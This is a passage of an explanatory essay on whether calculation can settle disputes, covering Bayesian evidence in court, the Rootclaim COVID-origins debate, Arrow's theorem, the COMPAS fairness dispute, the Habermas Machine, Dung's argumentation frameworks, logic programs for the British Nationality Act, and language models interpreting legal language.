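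The jury convicted. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in April 1996, in *Regina v Adams*, ordered a retrial and rejected the use of Bayes' rule by juries. The judges pointed out that jurors who broadly agreed on the weight of a piece of evidence might still give it different numbers, and that they could resolve the difference only by taking an average, "which would truly reflect neither party's view". The second jury heard the Bayesian method explained and also convicted, and this time the appeal failed.

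Aitken and Taroni think the judges were too defensive, and that lawyers should learn probability because uncertain evidence will keep coming to court. They prefer experts to present a likelihood ratio. This is a sensible division of labour, because a DNA expert may know how rare a profile is but has no special knowledge of whether an alibi is true. This approach works less well when nobody has good data on rarity. Slaw's *Probability, Nike Trainers, and Murder* (2011) describes a murder conviction that the Court of Appeal overturned in 2010. The evidence included a shoeprint, whose value depended on how common that kind of shoe was.

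### A $100,000 debate about COVID-19

The entrepreneur Saar Wilf believes that people can overcome such difficulties by applying Bayes' rule systematically to all the evidence. He founded Rootclaim, which publishes such calculations on disputed events and offers to bet on them. According to *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, Rootclaim calculated an 89 per cent probability that the virus behind COVID-19 came from research that modified viruses and escaped by accident. Peter Miller, who thought the virus had spread to people from animals, took the bet. Under Rootclaim's terms, each side put $100,000 in escrow.

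The two sides agreed on two judges. Before each of the three rounds, the debaters exchanged slides and answered written questions, and during the rounds the judges questioned them at length. Yuri Deigin argued for Rootclaim in the round on the virus's genetics. The blogger Scott Alexander watched 15 hours of the debate and reviewed it in *Practically-A-Book Review*. In February 2024 both judges decided in favour of an animal origin, and Miller won the money.

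Alexander also compared the calculations of six people, including both debaters, and the highest and lowest odds differed by 23 orders of magnitude. This gap exaggerates the real disagreement. Alexander wrote in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had convinced him Miller's most extreme figures were "100% trolling". Without Miller's answers, the range was still about seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million.

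Much of the gap came from likelihood ratios that nobody could measure. The first known cluster of cases was at a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. Weighing this evidence requires an estimate of how likely a virus from a laboratory would be to first attract notice there, and there have been far too few comparable leaks to calculate a frequency. Multiplying the ratios then magnifies differences between people's estimates. If two people differ by a factor of three on each of twelve pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of more than 500,000.

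Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blamed the way the judges handled the numbers. He wrote that Rootclaim had deliberately avoided extreme figures and that Miller had not. When the judges could not tell who was right, he argued, they chose figures between the two, which favoured the side with the more extreme ones.

Suppose, for example, that Wilf says one piece of evidence favours a laboratory origin by 10 to 1, Miller says another favours an animal origin by 10,000 to 1, and each thinks the other's evidence is worthless. A judge who halves the orders of magnitude in both figures gets about 3 to 1 for the laboratory and 100 to 1 for animals. The animal origin comes out ahead by about 30 to 1, even though the judge treated both men alike. Wilf had just lost $100,000, and the judges may have found Miller's evidence better. But he was right that any procedure that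 splits the difference rewards whoever exaggerates more.

Wilf did not change his mind, and governments and scientists still disagreed. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization said the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak. It had asked China for genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about laboratory work in the city, but had not received them.

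## Can a calculation settle a dispute about values?

The argument over the origin of COVID-19 might end if China released the missing genetic sequences. But new evidence would not settle a dispute in a town council whose members agree on every fact about a bridge but disagree about how much to spend to prevent a death.

### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality suddenly switch from what is the case to what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. He made the complaint at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume was attacking a hope much like Leibniz's, that ethics could reach "an equal certainty with geometry or algebra". Some philosophers took this for granted, he wrote, though none had managed a single step of the proof.

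In one of Hume's examples, an oak drops an acorn, and the sapling grows taller than the parent tree and kills it. The relation between the two trees is the same as between a murderer and the father he kills, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concluded that people cannot find guilt by comparing relations the way they do in algebra. Most readers will object that the murderer chose to kill and the tree did not. Hume answered that a choice is just a different cause of the same relation, which is not very convincing.

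His point about "ought" is stronger because it rests on logic alone. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* explains it by the old principle that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that is not already in the premises. "Closing the bridge would prevent 0.4 deaths" implies nothing about what the council ought to do until someone adds a premise such as "the council ought to spend up to $14.2 million to prevent a death".

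The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior found that the principle has exceptions. "The bridge is old" implies "the bridge is old or the council ought to close it". The argument would be just as valid if it ended "or the council ought to paint it", so it gives the council no guidance. Pigden therefore limits the rule to conclusions in which the moral words make a difference to the argument's validity.

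He also denies that the rule shows ethics to be subjective. "Fritz is a bachelor" does not imply "Fritz has no wife" by logic alone either, but it does once you add the definition of a bachelor. Similarly, with a definition of "good" in terms of natural facts, a computer could in principle derive moral conclusions from facts. Hume himself defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. But both sides would first have to accept such a definition, and people who disagree about values have reason to disagree about that too.

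Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude helps show when more facts will be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two researchers who agree that two treatments might each cure a different disease, but have money to develop only one. A good forecast could end their argument if both want to save as many lives as possible, but it might not if one of them cares most about sick children. In Stevenson's view, a fact is relevant to a moral argument only if it is likely to change what somebody wants. He concluded that science might leave "many disputes about values permanently unsolved". Yale apparently denied him tenure for saying that some of these disputes could not be resolved rationally.

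### If values have right answers

Moral realists think Stevenson was wrong about what moral disagreement is. They hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, gives the example of Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. On the realist view, at least one of them is mistaken, just as if they had disagreed about the age of the Earth.

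Realists have several explanations for why such arguments last so long. Many of the arguments depend on ordinary facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. People also resist moral views that would put them in the wrong. The American philosopher David Brink blames a lack of systematic reflection, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that people have worked on ethics without religious constraints for only a short time.

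The hardest cases for realists are disagreements that would continue even among well-informed, unbiased people who had thought the matter through. A possible example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that white Southerners in the United States were more likely than Northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. They traced this to settlers from herding societies, where a man with a violent reputation was less likely to lose his cattle. Some philosophers doubt that better information would remove the difference. Others reply that nobody knows whether it would, because neither group has examined its views systematically.

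Even if realism is true, the council's calculation may be no easier, because nobody can check the value of a life the way an engineer can open a joint to check for corrosion. Many philosophers recommend adjusting our principles and our judgments about particular cases until they fit together. But Tersman notes that descriptions of this method are vague and that philosophers disagree about whether to use it. Two people could also apply it carefully and reach different but equally coherent views. A realist who wants to calculate still needs either moral premises that both sides accept or a test of moral premises that both sides trust.

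### Bentham's sum

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought he had the premise. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he told legislators to aim at pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and explained how to measure them. The value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, one also considers whether the pleasure is likely to lead to more pleasures or to pain, and how many people the act affects.

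Bentham's procedure is to add up the values of all the pleasures an act would give one person and subtract the values of the pains. The next step is to repeat this for everyone else affected and add up the results. If the total is positive, the act is good on the whole. Bentham did not expect people to do this strictly before every decision, but he thought they should keep it in mind and that their judgments would be more exact the closer they came to following it.

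He gave no unit for intensity, so the result can depend on the units chosen. Suppose closing the bridge would reduce Ann's pleasure by 3 units, because she drives over it to work, and increase Ben's by 2, because he lives underneath and worries about it. The total is −1, so the bridge should stay open. If Ben's pleasure is measured in units half the size, the same feeling counts as 4, the total is +1, and the bridge should close.

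Bentham seems to have known about this problem. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him as writing that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" as add one man's happiness to another's. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that we cannot compare two people's satisfactions because nobody can measure what goes on in another person's mind, and many economists came to agree.

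Yet people make such comparisons all the time. A cook will drop Marmite pâté from the menu if one guest finds it revolting and the other only mildly prefers it to chocolate crêpes. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, defends a position between the cook's and Robbins's: evidence about people's choices and behaviour cannot establish the rate of exchange between Ann's units and Ben's, because many rates fit it equally well. People can still choose a rate for good reasons, for example by deciding that some observable sign or situation will count as the same level of welfare for everyone.

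This seems right, and it makes Bentham's sum possible, but choosing the rate requires a value judgment. Using a single dollar figure for every prevented death is one such judgment, and counting a dollar lost by a rich commuter the same as a dollar lost by a poor one is another. Bentham's method is also no use to a councillor who thinks the town should keep the bridge open because it promised to, whatever the effect on anyone's pleasure.

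### Why not just vote?

A council that cannot agree on values can still combine its members' opinions by a rule. When there are two options, there is a strong case for majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts any pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always breaks a tie in favour of an option that gains support.

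Majority voting can be a way to find the truth. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, that figure falls to about 2 per cent. A realist might hope to use this method for moral questions, but nobody can find out which kind of voters a council has without already knowing some of the right answers.

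With three options, voting may not produce an answer at all. Suppose the council can close the bridge, repair it or limit truck weights, and three councillors rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Close | Repair | Limit |
| Councillor 2 | Repair | Limit | Close |
| Councillor 3 | Limit | Close | Repair |

Two of the three prefer closing to repairing, two prefer repairing to a limit, and two prefer a limit to closing, so whatever the council chooses, a majority would prefer something else.

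In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of combining rankings avoids every such problem. He asked for a rule with five properties:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete group ranking, with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
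- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem is that when there are three or more options, no rule has all five.

People can manage without some of these properties. If the options are weight limits of 10, 20 and 30 tons, and each councillor likes a limit less the further it is from her favourite, cycles cannot occur. Many voting systems give up the fourth property. In the Borda count with four options, each voter gives 4 points to her favourite, 3 to the next, and so on. In the encyclopedia's example with 15 voters, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. If one voter who prefers x to z then moves x to the top of her ballot and z to the bottom, x wins by 52 to 51, although no voter has changed her mind about which of the two is better. Wilf complained that his judges rewarded exaggeration, and voting rules can do the same. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved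 in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot under any rule that always picks exactly one winner from at least three possible winners, unless the rule makes one voter a dictator.

Arrow's theorem also stops applying if the rule can compare how strongly different people feel. The council would then have to decide how the strength of Ann's preferences compares with Ben's, which it was hoping to avoid by voting.

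Voting on reasons is no safer. Suppose three judges must decide whether the contractor has to pay for the bridge deck. The contractor has to pay if and only if the contract covered the damage and the contractor failed to repair it in time.

| | Did the contract cover it? | Was the repair late? | Must the contractor pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
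| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The contractor therefore pays if the court votes on the premises, but not if it votes on the outcome. List (2012) describes this problem, called the discursive dilemma, as a generalisation of Condorcet's voting cycles and an instance of a deeper impossibility. The judges can agree in advance whether to vote on the premises or the outcome, and many courts have settled customs about this. But they cannot calculate which method is right, because the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

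### Two definitions of a fair risk score

A calculation can contribute a lot to a dispute even when it cannot settle it, as a dispute about a program used in American courts shows. The program, COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants, because among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended.

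Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool that is fair in Northpointe's sense must have unequal error rates whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants each, where 50 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B reoffend. In both groups, the tool misses 20 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it rates high-risk do reoffend.

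| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 50 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

A person in group A who would never have reoffended is three times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in group B. The general formula, where p is the share of the group that reoffends and precision is the share of high-risk people who do, is:

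false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups but p, the share who reoffend, is not, the false-positive rates must differ. A programmer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 6.7 per cent and keep precision at 80 per cent, but the tool would then miss 73 per cent of group A's reoffenders. In the real data, from 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Those figures depend on which offences the police learned of, so the two sides could also disagree about the inputs.

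The theorem shows that Northpointe could not build a tool that satisfies both definitions while the rates differ, unless the tool made almost no errors. But it gives no reason to prefer either definition. A defendant who would not have reoffended can fairly complain that such people are more likely to be wrongly rated high-risk in her group than in the other. A judge can reasonably object that she can't use a score that means different things for different people. The weight of each complaint depends partly on what courts do with the score, since a wrong high-risk rating does much less harm if it leads to extra help instead of a longer sentence. It also depends on how many people a court may wrongly treat as dangerous to avoid missing one who is. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. She calls fairness "a social and ethical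 concept, not a statistical one", and the judge of an AI debate about COMPAS would also have to get a definition of it from somewhere other than statistics.

### Statements that both sides endorse

Computers can also search for something that people with different values will all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

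The system works like a mediator who talks to each party in private. About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts. (Like any rule for combining rankings, this election has to break one of Arrow's conditions.) The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

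The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member also wrote statements and received a bonus for each one the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time, so the criticisms evidently helped.

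People's own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers subtracted the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. On average this score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than anything specific to the AI.

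The statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. By the researchers' measure, minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average and had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements. Their weight rose to 36 per cent after the criticisms. Participants nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but opinions about Brexit did not change.

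None of this shows that the groups moved towards better answers. The assembly left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if the participants' opinions are ill-informed, the resulting statement may be too. Even unanimity can rest on a mistake. For example, two men may both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning, but at least one of them is wrong.

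Critics have also questioned whether agreement is the right target. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections from 2025. In one, Volpe argues that Habermas never said people should steer a discussion towards consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with their freedom to reason together. In another, Palomo Hernández points out that someone has to choose what the system optimises, what data it learns from and how it combines opinions, and that each choice builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The second objection seems more serious because it applies to any system of this kind, however well it writes.

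Later work has tried to involve more people. According to *Habermolt* (2026), the main limit is now human attention, since participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but an agreement between representatives is weaker evidence that the people themselves agree, and they would have less chance to change their minds.

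*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests the less ambitious goal of having a group endorse an exact statement of what it disagrees about. Both halves of the town council could sign a statement that closing the bridge would prevent an expected 0.4 deaths and cost $5 million, and that they disagree about how much a town should pay to prevent a death. They would still have to vote, but they could stop arguing about the condition of the girders.

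## Can legal and everyday reasoning be written as rules for a machine?

The council and its contractor disagree about whether the words "ordinary wear" cover the damage to the bridge deck, not about the facts or the value of a life. Lawyers argue about such questions all the time but rarely prove anything the way a mathematician would.

A conclusion that follows from some premises by deduction still follows when more premises are added. Most legal and everyday conclusions, however, can be overturned by new information. A woman who sees lights on next door may conclude that her neighbours are home, then learn that the lights are on a timer. Both drawing the conclusion and later dropping it are reasonable. Her reasoning is defeasible, like the legal presumptions that Leibniz knew. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) credits the legal philosopher H. L. A.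 Hart with coining the word "defeasibility".

### Harry from Bermuda

In 1958 the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin attacked the idea that every serious argument can take the form of a geometrical proof. His best-known example concerns a man called Harry, and its main parts are:

- **Claim:** Harry is a British subject.
- **Data:** Harry was born in Bermuda.
- **Warrant:** A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.
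- **Rebuttal:** Harry's parents were aliens, or he has become an American.

People usually state the claim and the data but leave out the warrant until someone asks how they got from the data to the claim. Because the warrant holds only "generally", the claim needs a qualifier such as "presumably". If someone challenges the warrant, the speaker has to back it up, here by citing the nationality statutes. Other warrants need other kinds of backing, so a zoologist would defend "a whale will be a mammal" with a system of classification.

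A logician could turn this into a deduction by adding premises, such as that Harry's parents were not aliens and that he has not become an American. Toulmin thought this hid the difference between Harry's birth in Bermuda, which creates a presumption by itself, and the facts about his parents, which only remove one way of defeating it. The difference affects who has to produce evidence. In the deductive version, nobody could conclude anything about Harry until someone had ruled out every exception, and there may be no complete list of exceptions.

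Toulmin wanted logicians to learn from courts, and Ausín (2005), in *Leibniz and Toulmin*, finds a similar respect for lawyers' reasoning in Leibniz's scales.

Also in 1958, the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his collaborator Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca published a long study of argument, *The New Rhetoric*. Perelman had written his doctoral thesis on Frege, but he came to think that formal logic had little to offer people who argue about values. A proof is valid whoever reads it, but people who argue, in his view, are trying to win an audience's agreement, so they have to start from what that audience already accepts. An argument about lost trade may persuade a shopkeeper and not a nurse, though neither is unreasonable. On this view, a programmer who wants a machine to judge arguments has to decide whose premises to give it.

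### The last word

Toulmin's scheme describes the parts of an argument but gives no method for working out who wins when many arguments conflict. Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) supplied one, based on the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Its argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Once the attacks are listed, the calculation does not use the contents of the arguments.

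A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. To find what Dung calls the grounded extension of a finite framework, one first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats the second step until nothing new is added. The result is the set of arguments that even a very cautious person should accept.

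Suppose three people argue about Harry:

- A: Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British subject.
- B: A register lists his parents as aliens, so the usual rule does not apply to him.
- C: That entry is about another family with the same surname, so it shows nothing about Harry's parents.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so it is accepted first. C defends A by attacking B, so A is accepted next. If F(S) stands for all the arguments that a set S defends, the calculation is F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C} and F({A, C}) = {A, C}. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, here {A, C}, so Harry is presumably British.

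Now someone finds a marriage certificate showing that the entry is about Harry's parents after all. This adds a fourth argument, D, which attacks C. The same calculation gives {B, D}, so the conclusion about Harry no longer follows, although nobody has withdrawn an argument.

The method is less useful when two arguments attack each other. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, so presumably he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, so presumably he was not. Each argument has an attacker, so the first round accepts nothing and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. This example has two, one containing each argument, so a bolder reasoner may accept either. The dispute over the bridge deck might have the same structure. The contractor argues that the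 damage is not ordinary because nobody expected such heavy trucks, and the council argues that it is ordinary because roads wear out from trucks using them.

The calculation always finishes for a finite set of arguments, and anyone can check it by hand. But people must first decide which arguments attack which, and they may disagree. Someone who thinks the parents' nationality is legally irrelevant would not accept that B attacks A. The graph also leaves out how strong the arguments are. If two witnesses contradict each other, their graph is the same as the one for Nixon, even if one stood beside the car and the other only heard about it secondhand.

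In 2003 the British computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, drawing on Perelman, labelled each argument with the value it promotes and let each audience rank the values for itself. An attack fails for an audience that ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The argument for closing the bridge to save lives therefore survives the argument about lost trade for a councillor who ranks lives above trade, but not for one who ranks trade higher. Both councillors can see that they disagree because of their rankings, but the calculation cannot settle which ranking to adopt.

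### An Act of Parliament as a program

By the time Dung published his theory, a computer had already answered questions much like the one about Harry. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules without a lawyer's help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues describe the result in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). They chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and too new to have case law.

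The rules are in the style of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and have the form "this is true if these other things are true". Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if one parent was a citizen or settled in the country at the time. A slightly simplified version of the rule is:

x acquires British citizenship on date y *if* x was born in the UK *and* x was born on date y *and* y is on or after 1 January 1983 *and* x has a parent who qualifies on date y

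The program works backwards from the conclusion. To show that someone is a citizen, it checks each condition, using further rules where it has them and asking the user for the remaining facts. In the published example, the user wants to know whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. She enters that he was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, that his father is William, and several facts about William's status. The program then confirms that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1). At any point she can type "why" to see which rule a question comes from, and afterwards she can type "how" to see the steps behind the answer. A version with about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500.

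Writing the rules forced the team to fill gaps in the Act. Section 1(1) does not specify when a person becomes a citizen, so they assumed it was at birth. They also had to revise earlier rules when they reached later sections. For example, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry after the birth, and this affects whether the father counts as a parent under the Act. The team therefore had to add a date to every rule about who is someone's parent. Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A program can derive conclusions from them rigorously, but people can find the right axioms only by trial and error.

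The hardest problem concerned newborn babies found abandoned in the UK. The Act treats such a baby as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", which is a defeasible rule. Prolog has a simple way to handle exceptions called negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This usually works well. For example, if nobody can show that Peter has renounced his citizenship, it is sensible to assume that he has not.

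The same method can give the wrong answer for an abandoned baby. When both parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that either qualifies. It would therefore treat them as not qualifying, take this as showing "the contrary", and refuse the baby the citizenship that the Act requires. The team avoided this by having the user supply the negative facts about the parents. They also noticed that if someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the baby's citizenship has to be withdrawn. The Act has no provision for this, apparently because the drafters had not thought of it.

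The Act also uses phrases it does not define, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The team's simplest solution was to have the program give a conditional answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". That answer is accurate, but it does not settle a disagreement between an official and an applicant about Peter's character.

### Leith's objection

In 1986 Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to a law school in Belfast, published a fierce criticism of this kind of work, which he restates in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). He argues that law is agonistic, meaning that legal positions develop out of conflict between two sides, each with its own account of the facts and reading of the rules, and that a program containing one fixed reading misses this conflict. He finds it ludicrous to imagine two litigants waving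 printouts at a judge, each claiming that the computer has shown they should win. The barristers he and a colleague interviewed valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the statutes, and one said that the success of almost every case depends on the judge.

Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial College group, replied in *The Guardian* in 1987. Marek Sergot and colleagues had already said in the 1986 article that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning in general, only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), Kowalski and Sergot recommended systems with a single interpretation for the routine administration of complicated law, and more complex systems with several conflicting interpretations for vague or ambiguous law.

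Leith's claim that legal expert systems never succeeded seems too strong. Barristers mostly see disputed cases, but an official who processes benefit claims sees thousands of undisputed ones, and may still get them wrong because the regulations are so complicated. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, report that rule-based systems have greatly reduced such errors. Leith was right about the wilder promises, and quotes Kowalski's 1980 statement that first-order logic is the only suitable language for representing information. He may also be right about the systems meant to replace a lawyer's advice.

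### No vehicles in the park

Hart had explained in 1958 why rules of this kind leave some cases unsettled. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart later called this feature of language open texture, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. The rule's writers could not foresee everything someone might bring into the park, and they had not decided what they wanted in the cases they did not foresee. They may have meant to protect quiet, but until electric toy cars existed, they had no reason to weigh quiet against children's fun.

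The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on the purpose of the rule. Veterans might want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is doubtful that the rule forbids the memorial.

It is easy to write "x is forbidden in the park if x is a vehicle" in Prolog, but the program can't determine whether roller skates are forbidden until someone specifies whether they count as vehicles. The programmer could define a vehicle as "anything with wheels and a motor", but that would ban electric wheelchairs and allow a horse and cart. A longer definition would do better, though it might still give the wrong result for the next invention.

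Prakken and Sartor divide the work in a legal case into establishing the facts, classifying them under legal concepts, and deriving the consequences. Deduction is mainly useful for the last step. To classify the facts, lawyers rely on precedents, analogies, the purpose of the rule and the balance of interests. The contractor's case is almost entirely about classification. Once somebody decides that the damage is ordinary wear, a program with one rule can work out who pays.

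### Statutes as code

Several governments and research groups now try to write laws as code, an approach usually called "rules as code". In 2018 a New Zealand government team had policy staff, lawyers and programmers work together on versions of existing legislation that a computer could run. In France, computer scientists and lawyers developed Catala, a programming language in which the code for each article of a law stands next to its text, so that a lawyer can compare them. Catala also has a built-in way to write a general rule followed by exceptions, as legislators do. When its developers used it to encode French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's program. *Logical English for Legal Applications* (Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, 2021) presents a form of English that people can read as ordinary sentences and a computer can run as a logic program.

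Readable code makes mistakes easier to find, but somebody still has to choose between possible meanings. Prakken and Sartor give the example of a job that is open to "persons having a degree in economics and in law". This could mean people with both degrees or people with either one. A programmer has to write "and" or "or", and this decides who may apply. Baseball officials who needed an exact strike zone could adopt a new one, but a programmer in a benefits office has no authority to change the rules. A claimant who loses money because the programmer chose "and" can fairly object that Parliament never enacted that reading.

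Code may be most useful before a law is passed, while its drafters can still change the wording. A program can run a draft on thousands of imaginary cases and show the drafters results they did not intend. Officials who had helped to draft the Nationality Act made a similar point when they saw the Imperial College program in January 1984. If they had been able to use it earlier, they might have noticed the case of the baby whose parents turn up later.

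### Language models as translators and interpreters

Large language models can translate a statute into code in minutes, a task that once took a student a summer. They can also give an opinion on whether roller skates are vehicles, which a Prolog program could do only if a programmer had written a rule that covered them.

Tax law is a good test of translating law into logic because the answer is a number. In 2025 William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme tested language models combined with a logic program on cases based on the U.S. tax code. The model translated text into logical form, and the program did the deduction. The system did much better when it was given rules already translated into logic and examples of how to encode similar cases. This division makes sense because the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic, and a person can inspect the rules once and reuse them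 for every taxpayer.

AI translation has improved a lot since then, as the 11-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem showed in September 2026. But statutes are harder to check than mathematics in one respect. A mistranslated theorem often turns out to be unprovable, which exposes the mistake, whereas a program with a mistranslated benefits rule still runs normally while paying people the wrong amount.

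Judges have begun to consider using language models to interpret legal language. In 2024 an American appeals court heard an insurance dispute that raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". The court decided the case on other grounds, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately that he had asked ChatGPT the question and that such models might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words. He argued that they learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing, which is where ordinary meaning comes from.

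The evidence from 2025 was discouraging. Abhishek Purushothama, Nathan Schneider and colleagues asked models whether legal terms covered particular situations, and varied the format of the question. The models often reached very different conclusions when only the format had changed, and their answers matched people's judgments weakly or moderately at best. The law professor Jonathan Choi likewise found that models' readings of legal text depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the choice of model. A lawyer could therefore try many prompts and show the court only the one that gave the most favorable answer, which would not establish what a word means.

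Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may well be more consistent. With a consistent model, the lawyer would gain little by trying fifty prompts, but consistency would not show that the model's reading was right. Hart argued that the people who made the rule had not settled the case, so there may be no earlier decision for the model to find. A model that answers "yes, roller skates are vehicles" has made a choice that the town left open, and its reasons may be hard to separate from patterns in its training data.

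When a model is used as a translator, both sides can at least find the disputed "and" in the code and argue about it, but they can't inspect the choice a model makes internally when it is used as an interpreter. The Imperial College program was more limited than either, but its answer about Peter showed which question a person still had to decide. A model's decision about what "ordinary wear" means can end the dispute between the council and the contractor only if they have agreed beforehand to accept it, which would make the model their arbitrator.

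## What happens when a machine is made the arbitrator?

The town's maintenance contract could have required an arbitrator to settle any dispute about "ordinary wear". The loser would have to accept the ruling because it had agreed to do so before the deck cracked, but it would not have to admit that the other side was right.

Both sides have good reason to make that promise, because neither knows yet which side the wording will favour. Suppose a lawsuit over $100,000 of repairs would cost each side $40,000, and arbitration would cost each side $10,000. A quick arbitrator may make more mistakes than a court. But if each side is as likely to gain from a mistake as to lose from one, the mistakes cancel out on average and each side still saves $30,000.

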